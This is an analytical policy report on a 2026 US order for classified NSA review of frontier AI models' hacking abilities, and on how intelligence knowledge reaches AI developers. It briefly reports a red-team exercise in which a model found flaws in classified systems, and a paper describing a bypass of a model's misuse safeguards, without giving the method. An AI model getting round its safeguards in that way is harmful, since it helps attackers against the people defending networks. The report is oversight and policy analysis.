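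### The June 2026 order, step by step

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets up the following procedure:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA have 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to develop a classified way of measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and to determine the threshold for a "covered frontier model". They must consult White House officials and the Commerce Department.
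2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets the threshold.
3. The NSA's director makes the determination, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Defense Department.
4. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Confidentiality and security rules apply, as do limits on how the government may use the model.
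5. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who will get the model early, mainly to help protect critical infrastructure.

Every step by the developer is voluntary. The order also states that it doesn't authorise a mandatory licensing or approval system for new models.

The third step could mean that the director sets the threshold, applies it to each model, or does both. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* interprets it to mean that the director decides which models qualify. Under any of these readings, the Commerce Department has a say in designing the process, but the director isn't required to consult it about the result. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, highlights the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian body such as NIST.

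The 30 days were a compromise. A May draft had allowed 90, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Thirty days should be enough to run the tests, since GPT-6.2 Astra needed only hours to get through AISI's hardest network. It is much less likely to be enough for checking thousands of reported flaws or repeating a trial with human operators.

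The order does not require the NSA to report its decisions to Congress, and it gives developers no way to appeal them. The intelligence committees can still ask about the decisions because they oversee the agency. By law, the committees must receive an annual count of the software flaws that agencies keep secret, but the order does not require an equivalent count of models.

### What the August framework added

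A White House official said on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete by its deadline (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Officials discussed it with the industry the next day. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the government would show the details only to participating companies (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

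Two of its provisions became known through leaks. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* cites a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google asked to continue A/B testing during development without government interference, and that the White House agreed. In A/B testing, a company gives different users different versions of a product and compares the results. If those users include ordinary customers, some may use a version of a powerful model before the government has finished reviewing it.

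The other provision excludes open-weight models, though the order itself makes no such exception. Testing before release is most valuable for these models, because nobody can withdraw them or monitor their use afterwards. The exclusion already leaves a large gap in testing. AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, was about as good at hacking as Mythos 5. The government hasn't publicly explained the exclusion. It may have reasoned that testing would burden only American developers, since Chinese companies would keep publishing their models without asking the NSA.

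More details came out through a lawsuit. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, asked for the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. On 30 October the government refused to release anything, although it had reached an agreement with the group in September (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). It did have to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list, which has 30 records and 60 pages:

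- the framework itself, seven pages dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of an executive order from May, which the government cites as its record of the legal authority for the framework
- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, naming the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release

The messages run from 25 June to 17 September, so the government was already clearing customers for at least one covered model five weeks before it finished the framework. The government says the names come from confidential customer lists that companies gave to the White House. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Protect Democracy's account of its case, Allen (2026) complains that officials are choosing which customers get access without any oversight from Congress or the public. These facts support part of that complaint.

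The government says that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This is plausible for the tests, since a published set of hacking problems would help attackers improve their own systems, and later models could learn the answers. It is less plausible for all seven pages of the framework, because a rule about who decides, how long a review takes or how a company can object contains no exploit. In August, five Democratic senators asked for an unclassified explanation, with a classified annex if necessary, which would have let the government publish the rules and keep the tests secret. Without such an explanation, a hospital that buys a reviewed model doesn't know what the government tested or what counted as passing.

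### What a test can gain from secrecy

No agency has described its classified tests, so outsiders can only infer their advantages from what agencies have and public testers lack.

The agencies' most distinctive asset is their stock of undisclosed software flaws. A model can't have read about these flaws, so if it finds one, it has done the work itself. Suppose an agency gives a model the software containing 40 of its secret flaws, and the model finds 12. The agency can estimate that the model finds about 30 per cent of flaws of that kind, with a plausible range of 18 to 45 per cent. It also has a working exploit for each flaw, so it can check the answers quickly, and it may have records of how long its own staff took. If its experts took two years to find the 12 flaws and the model took a weekend, the agency has measured the model's uplift on undisclosed flaws, which no public benchmark can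 do.

Such a test can include only flaws that the agency already knows about. A model that missed all 40 but found 40 others would score zero unless the testers also checked its other findings. A low score would mean that the model doesn't duplicate the agency's work, but the model could still be good at finding other flaws.

An agency can also test a model on working government networks guarded by people, whereas AISI's ranges had no live defenders. It would learn which alarms the model set off and how long the defenders took to notice, the information most obviously missing from public tests.

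Configurations of foreign targets are more sensitive. An agency that has spied on a foreign ministry's network can build a copy to practise on. Defense One reports that current and former officials told The New York Times the NSA was evaluating how well Mythos could identify weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. It isn't public whether the agency used copies or the networks themselves. Testing a model on a real foreign network would be much the same as spying with it.

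### What it costs

A secret test can expose the undisclosed flaws that make it valuable. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer's logs may record the software it examined and the flaw it found. Even a short report can reveal a flaw, because an engineer who hears that a model broke into a certain make of router can run the same model on that router and find out how. The risk grows with the number of tests. If each test had a 2 per cent chance (an invented figure) of exposing part of the agency's stock of flaws, 20 tests would have a 33 per cent chance of doing so at least once.

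Running the model on the government's classified computers removes most of this danger. But the developer must then trust the government with a copy of its most valuable product, which is presumably one reason the order mentions insider risk and intellectual property.

A leak of the flaws that the model misses would hurt the agency more than a leak of those it finds, because anyone with the released model might soon find the latter too. The agency could avoid both problems by testing only with flaws that it had decided to disclose and that the software's maker hadn't yet patched. But the government disclosed only 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, about three a month, so the samples would be very small unless that number has risen a great deal.

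Secrecy also limits who can catch a mistake. The reviewers need security clearances, knowledge of hacking and experience of getting good work out of AI models, and few people can have all three. If they give a model poor tools or too small a token budget, they will underrate it. Public testers have made the same mistake, but they have rivals who notice and say so. A developer could catch such mistakes in a secret test if it saw the details, and the order allows agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". But a company that wants to release its model has a reason to dispute a high score.

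### Did Mythos break into classified systems within hours?

One result of a secret test has become famous. Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June 2026 that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He said his source was General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. Rudd's own words aren't public.

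Less than two weeks later, an unnamed US official gave a milder account that differed from the earlier one on the main point, in the Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*.

| Question | Warner, citing Rudd | The official |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Mythos "broke into" systems | Mythos identified certain vulnerabilities in a testing exercise |
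| How fast? | Hours | Hours to find them, with no time given for exploiting them |
| How many systems? | "Almost all" the classified ones | No number |
| Who took part? | Not specified | Anthropic and US intelligence agencies, through Project Glasswing |

The official didn't contradict Warner outright, but said that finding flaws within hours doesn't mean exploiting them within hours. That leaves open the possibility that Mythos did exploit them, perhaps later. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) notes that this was a red-team exercise, not a real breach, and that Warner was arguing for mandatory tests before release. A dramatic example helped his case, but that is no reason to think he invented it.

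"Almost all of our classified systems" can be literally true only if the agencies tested nearly all of them, which seems unlikely. Warner, or Rudd before him, may have meant almost all the systems in the exercise, which could be five or 50. It is also unclear what access Mythos had at the start. Governments usually keep classified networks apart from the internet, so the testers probably started it inside the network, where it could skip the break-in that a foreign attacker would find very hard. Whether it had the systems' source code, and whether defenders were trying to stop it, are also unknown.

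The missing baseline matters even more. Warner added "not in weeks", which suggests a comparison with human testers, but no figures for them are public. Mythos saved the NSA's own red team a lot of time if the team usually gets into nine out of ten such systems in three weeks, but did something its experts couldn't if they usually get into only two. Results for other models on the same systems would also help. In a letter that month opposing the government's temporary restrictions on Anthropic's models, more than 100 security experts and executives said that Mythos was "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

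The official's version is entirely credible, because in public tests Mythos had already found flaws in well-examined software and could sometimes take over a simulated company network. Warner's stronger version may also be true, but it can't be used to estimate uplift because it leaves out the number of systems, the starting access and the human comparison. The NSA presumably has this information.

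### Reports of rejected models

In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (6 December 2026), VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. He wrote that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime and mostly approved of it.

VandeHei co-founded Axios and had just spent a week talking to people in Washington and San Francisco, but he names no models, dates or sources for this claim. Part of it fits public information, since the government used export controls in June to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw two models. If "several" includes those two, there may be only one or two more. He also writes that the government asked AI companies to pause certain work on the mathematics of code-breaking. That request concerned research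 rather than a finished model, so it should probably be counted separately.

"Rejected" is the more surprising word, since the June order doesn't authorise the government to reject anything. Officials could have asked a company to hold a model back, and the company could have agreed. They could also have used or threatened other powers, such as export controls or the loss of government contracts, in which case the company might not have felt that the scheme was voluntary.

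VandeHei doesn't say why the government acted or whether the NSA or the White House made the decisions. The government might have stopped a model because of a high score on the NSA's tests, weak safeguards, a risk of theft by China or a quarrel with the developer. Only a high score would show that the secret tests had found something.

### The tester also wants the models

VandeHei's claim that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to red-team top models is too dismissive of CAISI, which had completed dozens of evaluations before the order existed. But the NSA's staff, unlike CAISI's, run hacking operations against foreign governments, so they are more likely to know whether a model's clever way of hiding in a network would fool a real defender.

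The agency has this skill because it spies, and it wants to use the same models for spying. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an industry audience, according to Defense One. Under a separate directive issued in June, defence and intelligence agencies must get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. The NSA was already trying out Mythos for testing American military defences and studying foreign networks.

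This gives the NSA several interests in the outcome of a review, some of which conflict. As a customer, it wants developers to keep building stronger models, but as a spy agency it would like to keep them from rivals, which is a reason to call a model dangerous and restrict it. It also benefits because the government gets the model 30 days before other trusted partners. If the terms of access allow it, the agency could spend that month looking for flaws to exploit while the companies that could repair them wait for access. The order refers to limits on use, but the terms are unpublished.

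The NSA's secret stock of software flaws also gives it a motive to delay a model's release. If a test shows that a new model easily finds flaws the NSA is using, releasing the model will help defenders fix them, and delaying it will keep them usable a little longer. The public interest may well favour telling the software's makers at once. But the Vulnerabilities Equities Process requires early review of a flaw only when somebody is exploiting it, not when a model has found it. Nobody has shown that the NSA has ever delayed a model for this reason, but the test results are classified, so an outsider would have no way to tell.

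Something similar happened publicly in spring 2026, when the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to another 70 organisations so that they could repair their software. One of its reasons was doubt about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. The White House is not the NSA, and it was also concerned about national security. But its objection shows that the government's needs as a customer can influence who else gets a model.

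The NSA probably has little reason to deceive itself about what a model can do. Its operators will rely on the same model, and an inflated score would lead them to trust it in operations where failure has serious consequences. The conflict is more likely to affect what the agency does with an accurate score: whether it calls the model covered, how long it makes others wait, and what it tells the White House and the developer.

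The process for secret software flaws handles the same conflict somewhat better. The NSA runs its secretariat, but the other board members, including Commerce, can outvote the Defense Department. For AI models, the NSA's director consults a shorter list of officials and decides alone. If TRAINS members work at the same level of classification, adding Commerce to that list and having a few cleared CAISI staff read the test results would expose no more secrets than TRAINS already handles.

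## How agency knowledge reaches AI companies and civilian testers

Agency hackers and officials already take their experience with them when they leave for security firms, AI developers and testing bodies. Agencies also share selected information through briefings, public warnings and joint projects. Letting a few cleared civilians read the NSA's test results would add another channel.

### People who change jobs

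Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, loses most of its people within a few years because it relies on conscripts. It takes about 1,000 recruits a year, most of them barely 19, according to Calcalist's *From Unit 8200 to Wiz's $32B exit*. They serve three to five years, so unless the unit is growing, roughly 1,000 people must leave each year.

Many veterans of Israel's Unit 8200 start companies. SecurityWeek's *From IDF to Inc* cites Gil Shwed and Shlomo Kramer, who served together in the unit and later co-founded the firewall maker Check Point. The investment firm Ibex studied nearly 200 Israeli security companies sold in the previous 15 years. Almost half of the founders whose companies sold for over $100 million in the past decade had served in Unit 8200. This is weak evidence that secret knowledge made them successful, because the unit gets an early pick of each year's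 draftees, who might have done well anyway, and the study leaves out companies that failed.

SecurityWeek contrasts them with staff at the NSA and GCHQ, who it says are expected to stay for life and tend to join boards or become consultants when they retire. But some have left to start or join companies. Jay Kaplan and Mark Kuhr left the NSA and in 2013 founded Synack, which pays vetted hackers to test its customers' systems. The Washington Post reported in 2018 that the NSA had lost several hundred hackers, engineers and data scientists since 2015. In Britain, Ian Levy, the NCSC technical director who explained the country's process for handling secret flaws, later joined Amazon. There seem to be no public figures for how many former hackers from either agency now work on AI.

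The best-known move from an agency to an AI developer does fit SecurityWeek's description. Paul Nakasone, who ran the NSA when it created its AI centre, joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee in June 2024, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board* (2024). A director can ask whether a company has tested for the right threats, but doesn't build the tests.

Not all testing companies were founded by people from the agencies. Calcalist's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits* describes the founders of Irregular, which tests models for OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government. One had been an AI researcher at IBM, the other had managed projects at Google, and they met through competitive debating. Irregular still produced some of the only public evidence on how well models evade detection.

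### What a leaver may say

A former NSA hacker can use general skills learned on the job, but can't reveal the security flaws the agency keeps secret, the networks it has entered or the sources it relies on. Staff with access to secrets sign a non-disclosure agreement that binds them for life. They must also submit writing and talks about their work for *pre-publication review*, in which the agency checks for secrets. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take the profits from a book that Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published without this review. The government didn't argue in the case that the book contained secrets.

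Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 also makes it a crime for a former GCHQ employee to disclose, without permission, any information about security or intelligence that they got through the job. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the disclosure did harm.

A leak doesn't end these secrecy duties. Anyone can download EternalBlue and write about it, but a former NSA employee who helped build it still may not say how long the work took. An AI company would like to compare that number with the time a model takes to do similar work.

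Judgement is much harder to police. Suppose a former operator at an AI company tells colleagues to spend less time counting exploits and more time measuring how often the model sets off alarms. The advice reveals no secret operation, though it may draw on dozens. If the colleagues ask how often alarms ended real operations, the operator probably can't answer, so they have to decide how far to trust the advice without seeing the evidence. Hiring from agencies therefore helps a company ask better questions but gives it few of the figures it needs for a baseline.

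### Project Raven and the rules on foreign work

Former agency staff can also sell their skills to other governments. In January 2019 Reuters exposed Project Raven, a team in Abu Dhabi that hacked for the United Arab Emirates. More than a dozen former American intelligence staff had worked there, at first through a Maryland contractor and later through DarkMatter, an Emirati company. Lori Stroud, who had worked for the NSA, told Reuters that the team spied on activists and journalists, and that she had found Americans among its targets.

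The team didn't need the software flaws that the NSA kept secret. Its best-known tool, Karma, could break into an iPhone once an operator entered a phone number or email address, and former members said the Emirates had bought it from a foreign supplier. Even with Karma, the Emirates wanted experienced people to run the spying. The Americans looked for weaknesses in each target, obtained or built the software to exploit them, and helped monitor the victims, though an Emirati usually launched the attack.

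In September 2021 three former members agreed to pay about $1.7 million to resolve US criminal charges of computer crimes and of providing military services abroad without a licence. These charges didn't require prosecutors to show that anyone had revealed a secret.

The employment rules had been weak. Staff with access to the most sensitive intelligence had to report work for a foreign government for up to two years after leaving, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Former Intelligence Employees Must Report Foreign Jobs*, but the requirement didn't ban such work. After Raven, Congress added a temporary ban in March 2022 and a permanent one for some countries that December. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, people leaving sensitive intelligence posts now face these limits:

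- They may never do security, intelligence or military work for the governments of China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba or Syria, or for companies those governments control or mainly finance.
- They must wait 30 months before doing such work for any other foreign government.
- They must report any such work when they accept it and every year afterwards.

People who break these rules can face up to five years in prison, but exceptions have become easier to get. An earlier directive, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Requirements for Certain Employment Activities by Former Intelligence Community Employees*, allowed an exception to the permanent ban only if refusing it would gravely damage American intelligence operations. Since December 2024, the head of the person's former agency can grant an exception after finding that it won't harm national security.

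The law covers work for allied governments as well as rival ones. A hacker whose post the NSA has designated as sensitive would apparently need a waiver to advise AISI on hacking tests within 30 months of leaving, because AISI is part of a foreign government. The same person could join OpenAI the day after leaving without breaking this law. Intelligence chiefs must tell Congress each year how many former employees work for foreign governments, but this law doesn't require them to report how many join American AI companies.

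### How soon the knowledge goes stale

A leaver's secrets can also lose value during the 30-month wait. At the rediscovery rate of 12.7 per cent a year from Herr and colleagues' study, about 71 per cent of an agency's secret flaws would still be secret at the end of it. If AI raised the rate to 50 per cent a year, about 18 per cent would still be secret.

General skill lasts far longer than knowledge of particular flaws. In the Ibex study, the chief executives of companies that sold for over $100 million were 38 on average at the time of the sale. Most conscripts leave Unit 8200 in their early twenties, so a typical chief executive had been out for about 15 years. Any flaws they remembered were probably useless by then, but they may still have benefited from understanding how attackers work and from having friends in the business.

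A former operator's sense of what is hard for a model will go out of date faster than their sense of what is hard for people, which may hold up for years. AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows more than eightyfold in 30 months. Someone who last tried a model before leaving the agency could be badly wrong about what the newest one needs help with.

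Moving people back and forth for short periods deals with this better than one permanent move. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's chief AI officer, became AISI's interim director in the autumn of 2025. He returned to GCHQ about 11 months later, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). By then, on AISI's estimate, models could handle hacking tasks about five times as long as those they could handle when he arrived. He could bring an agency's knowledge of attackers to AISI and take recent knowledge of models back to GCHQ.

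### What passes through official channels

Agencies can give outsiders information that a former employee would break the law by sharing. The channels for sharing it differ in who may see the secrets and how much detail reaches the people who need it.

| Channel | What enters | Who may see it | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified briefings | Intelligence on attackers and their methods | Company staff with clearances | Advice that they often can't explain to colleagues |
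| Joint advisories | Secret and commercial evidence, with sources removed | Everyone | Warnings, sometimes with technical clues |
| NSA's collaboration centre | The agency's intelligence and companies' network data | Partner companies see an unclassified version | Leads for defenders, and a fuller picture for the NSA |
| Classified tests | An unreleased model | Cleared testers | A verdict, with as much explanation as the agency allows |
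| Company engineers inside the NSA | Knowledge of how to use the model | NSA staff and the engineers | A model better suited to the agency's work |
| AISI and the NCSC | Models, test designs and advice on threats | Selected staff at each body | Findings for developers and ministers, many of them public |

The NSA opened its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center in late 2020 in a business park outside the agency's fence. In the first year, its staff and companies exchanged analysis thousands of times, and some of that analysis drew on intercepted foreign communications (NSA (2021)). An official told MeriTalk that the agency could now warn companies within hours about Chinese attacks on critical infrastructure. She also counted it as a success when a company said the information wasn't useful and explained what it needed instead, which is feedback the agency doesn't get from a written advisory.

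Companies also supply information to the NSA. Rob Joyce, who by then ran the agency's defensive arm, said that combining defence contractors' data with intercepts had led to some large operations against attackers, according to Defense Daily's *NSA Collaboration With DIB Paying Dividends For Cybersecurity In Other Sectors*.

A single lead from an intelligence agency could help an AI developer a lot. If the NSA shared the address of a server that a foreign hacking unit used, the developer could search its logs for matching accounts and read what the unit had asked the developer's model to do. The lead wouldn't show what the unit could do without AI, and the NSA might be unable to share that without revealing how it had watched the unit.

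Work on nuclear risks offers a precedent for sharing a result without the secrets behind it. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, as CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* notes. In 2025 the agency and Anthropic announced that they had built a filter to spot dangerous nuclear conversations, which Anthropic could use without learning how to build a bomb. A filter for hacking is harder to make because a criminal and a hired security tester may ask a model for the same thing.

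### Engineers inside the NSA

In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA to help it use Claude Mythos for offensive hacking. The engineers were helping to adapt the model for specialised uses, according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, but the newspaper's sources didn't know whether the engineers assisted in live operations. Curry (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, reports that the agency had first used Mythos on its own systems and then looked for flaws in Microsoft's.

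This arrangement mostly sends knowledge into the agency, which should reduce the risk that expert hackers underrate a model because they use it badly. Some knowledge may also flow back to the company. An engineer who watches Mythos fail on a realistic copy of a ministry's network learns something that no public test would reveal, but could tell the team training the next model only what the NSA had cleared. The NSA might clear a general finding, such as that the model gets lost in old Windows domains, but it almost certainly wouldn't clear the details of the domain.

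The engineers' employer also has an interest in what the NSA concludes. The engineers may help the agency get good results from a product it buys, and the agency's director may have to decide whether that product's successors count as covered models. The agency could limit this conflict of interest by having other staff run the tests that decide a model's status.

The NSA is also bringing in models without relying on visiting engineers. General Rudd set up a task force of NSA and Cyber Command staff to work out how to run models from OpenAI, Google and other companies on top-secret networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. If the task force succeeds, agency hackers will find out for themselves how much each model helps them, but the companies may learn less than they would if their engineers were present.

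### The British arrangement

In *Securing the age of AI*, an NCSC technical director named only as Kate tells Powell that AISI, a civilian body, is largely responsible for AI safety testing in Britain. The NCSC, an intelligence agency's cyber centre, works with AISI on models that are good at hacking and on how well their safeguards hold up.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has needed agency help from the start. Working out how a model could lead to real harm often takes "highly sensitive information" about attackers, according to the institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The institute splits its staff into groups with named members, who see only what their work requires, and gives each AI company and each test of an unreleased model a code name. GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, sat on the advisory board in the institute's first year (AISI).

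The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly sessions in which specialists from AISI and the NCSC helped nine government organisations search their own published code with AI models. The sessions produced 407 findings, some critical, for £13,000 in model use, or about £32 each. That figure excludes the cost of the staff who checked the findings, and some of the weaknesses were already known. The government fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited them.

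Because the code was already public, departments could show it to AI companies with little extra review. A planned second phase will include closed code, which will better test whether the arrangement works with sensitive material.

The main advantage over the American system is that AISI publishes much of its method, including mistakes such as the one in Zero Energy's router settings. But outsiders can't tell how much secret advice shaped its tests, or whether GCHQ knows of an attack that AISI has never tested for.

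The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI has no regulatory role and that many people fear its work is insufficient. AISI's closeness to GCHQ may change what it studies. In *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director* (2025), Hersey interpreted Beaumont's appointment as a step towards security and defence and away from safety. Beaumont's successor, Henry de Zoete, is a technology adviser and entrepreneur who helped set up the institute. In July 2026 the UK government announced that AISI would move to the Cabinet Office (*Machinery of Government changes*), so its links to GCHQ may change again.

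### Where the channels fail

The people who most need classified information often aren't cleared to receive it. Many of the clearances that government work on an AI crisis would require are open only to American citizens, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), and AI companies employ many foreign researchers. A company's security chief may therefore be cleared to hear a briefing when the engineer who knows how to change the model is not.

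Bringing the engineers into government is also slow. The institute found that even the faster hiring routes take three to six months. If an agency started hiring a specialist on the first day of a 30-day model review, that person would arrive at least two months after the review ended. Hiring rules also forbid consultants from doing work that regular staff already do, which could keep them from joining an existing test team.

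Another problem is that a developer given a verdict without reasons can't tell which safeguards it needs or whether the testers made a mistake. Suppose the NSA tells a developer that its model is too good at hacking to release widely. If the model is especially good at finding flaws in routers, the developer could restrict that kind of request. If it is better at staying hidden in a network, the developer needs different safeguards.

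Agencies have a reason to say little, because even a yes-or-no verdict can help reveal their threshold. If a developer could submit versions of a model with steadily adjusted abilities, each verdict would halve the range in which the threshold could lie. Four verdicts would narrow that range to a sixteenth of its original size, and the developer could then build a model that fell just short of the threshold. AISI similarly worries about revealing its methods to companies, and wants guarantees that they won't log its tests.

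The American review may exclude a company's own staff too. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) describes reported rules that keep submitted models in high-security environments, with detailed access logs and limited access for employees. If "employees" includes the developer's staff, the people best able to spot a badly run test may not see it. Allied governments outside the process don't get the framework's details either, according to Axios, so AISI may not know what an American verdict means.

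Political disputes can stop agencies and AI companies from sharing knowledge even when the technical arrangements work. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", objecting to uses such as mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In March the administration labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Three months later, its engineers were reportedly working inside the NSA, which is part of the same department. Both sides evidently found the work too useful to give up, but the dispute gives Anthropic reason to be careful about what its engineers disclose and gives officials reason to withhold secrets from the company.

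### Proposals for better sharing

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wants agencies and AI companies to exchange more intelligence about attackers. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum could act as a single point of contact. A more ambitious version is an *information sharing and analysis center* for AI, which a Senate working group led by Chuck Schumer had raised earlier. Banks and power companies already have such centres, which collect reports of attacks from their members and pass on warnings.

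A centre like that could piece together attacks that hackers split between AI providers. It wouldn't help much with measuring uplift, because its members would still lack a baseline for what attackers can do without AI.

CSET also proposes that a civilian body such as CAISI or another Commerce Department bureau receive sensitive findings and pass them to whoever can act on them. A private tester that found a worrying ability in a model could then report it without first working out which agency to call. CSET accepts that some intelligence is too sensitive to share because it would expose sources or methods, but warns that too much secrecy could breed mistrust between countries.

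RAND sets out four ways to improve the security of advanced AI: standards that the government enforces, government approval of its own AI suppliers, an industry group that certifies companies, and self-regulation with more sharing of intelligence and expertise. Self-regulation would be the easiest to start because it needs the least new authority, but either side could withdraw after their next dispute. Enforced standards would last longer, and the government would be under more pressure to explain what they required if it punished companies for not meeting them.

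None of these proposals by itself gives uncleared engineers the reasons behind a secret verdict. Intelligence agencies have an old method for doing that, the *tear line*. Below this line, a secret report has a second version that leaves out the sources, which the reader can pass on. For an AI test, that version could state which stage of an attack the model had improved, what access the model started with, and how its time compared with that of the agency's own staff. "Twenty times as fast as our experts at getting from one machine to another" identifies no flaw, target or source. Rivals could infer something about the experts' speed from it, so an agency might prefer to release a range.

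## Cases in which secret and open judgements could be compared

Agencies rarely release even a sanitised summary of what they know, so outsiders can usually compare secret and open judgements only when events make some of that information public. That happened at least three times in 2026. The US government put export controls on two Anthropic models and relented 18 days later. AI companies found weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet. A Claude model solved an old puzzle about numbers the NSA had supplied for a standard.

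### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic offered Fable 5 with safeguards against misuse, and only approved organisations could use Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic withdrew both models from all users, including Americans. Critics understood the controls to be based on a research paper from outside Anthropic that reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

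Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, appeared to be the only outside expert who had read that paper. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that Anthropic had sent it to her privately and asked for her opinion. She thought it fell far short of justifying the controls. The test software contained only flaws that were already public or that the researchers had planted, and in her view the models had done ordinary defensive work. She argued that nobody could remove that ability without making the models worse at defence.

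Moussouris knows both subjects. She sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, and she helped renegotiate an international export-control agreement whose 2013 rule on "intrusion software" was so broad that it also covered sharing flaw reports. But Anthropic chose her as a reader, and no second reader was in a position to disagree. The public had to trust her description of the paper, much as it would have had to trust an official's.

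She also signed the security experts' open letter, which called Mythos "not uniquely good" at hacking tasks and asked the Commerce Secretary to lift the controls and re-examine the analysis behind them. According to Luta Security, her colleagues hadn't read the paper, but their claim about Mythos didn't depend on it and can be checked with public tests.

The test results are mixed for June and clearer for October. GPT-5.5 had matched the first version of Mythos Preview on AISI's 32-step network, but Mythos was well ahead in Booz Allen's comparison, which gave the models no extra tools. Moussouris had predicted that many foreign and open-weight models would match Fable and Mythos within months. She was right about at least one model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched them in AISI's October tests.

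Those four months are also the best argument for the government. If maintainers need weeks to patch each batch of flaws, keeping a strong model from attackers for four months has some value, though these controls kept it from the maintainers too. Officials may also have known more than the paper's readers. A day earlier, Senator Warner had made his claim about Mythos and the classified systems, and anyone in government who believed even a milder version would have found a gap in Fable 5's safeguards far more alarming than Moussouris did. Her review is good evidence that the paper was a weak reason for the controls, but it can't show that the government had no better one. Acting first also made some sense, because a government can lift a control after 18 days but can't undo attacks that happen while it waits.

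The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* reports that Anthropic restored both models but gave Fable 5 stricter filters, which pass suspicious requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic admitted that the filters would flag harmless requests more often "during routine coding and debugging tasks". Since the government accepted the same models with stricter filters, it was probably more worried about the safeguards than about the models' abilities, or else it wanted a concession before backing down.

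Whether the filters were worthwhile depends on numbers that Anthropic is best placed to know. As an invented example, suppose one coding request in 1,000 is malicious, and the stricter filters catch 99 per cent of malicious requests instead of 90 per cent but flag 5 per cent of harmless ones instead of 1 per cent. In 100,000 requests, the change stops nine more malicious ones and sends about 4,000 more harmless ones to the weaker model. That may be worthwhile if one of the nine would have helped someone shut down a hospital. It achieves nothing if the attackers switch to another company's model, as Moussouris expects.

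The critics got most of what they wanted within three weeks, but that doesn't show they were right about the danger. No one can say whether the original alarm was reasonable until any classified evidence behind the order is made public.

### Weaknesses in widely used encryption

Much of the internet's encryption depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. RSA, one of the oldest systems still in use, depends on the difficulty of splitting a huge number into its prime factors, and elliptic-curve cryptography depends on a problem about points on a curve. A large quantum computer could solve both, so NIST has issued *post-quantum* standards that use different mathematics, mainly problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Unlike an ordinary software flaw, a weakness in the mathematics affects every program that uses the method,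 and the only full repair is to change the method.

VandeHei reports that from the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the NSA and CAISI that their models were advancing on this mathematics much faster than expected. The companies hadn't broken any encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the agency asked the two companies to stop and wanted any later work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with the NSA. A Reuters report in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) adds that Anthropic had held back such work since October and that Google's had nearly stopped in November.

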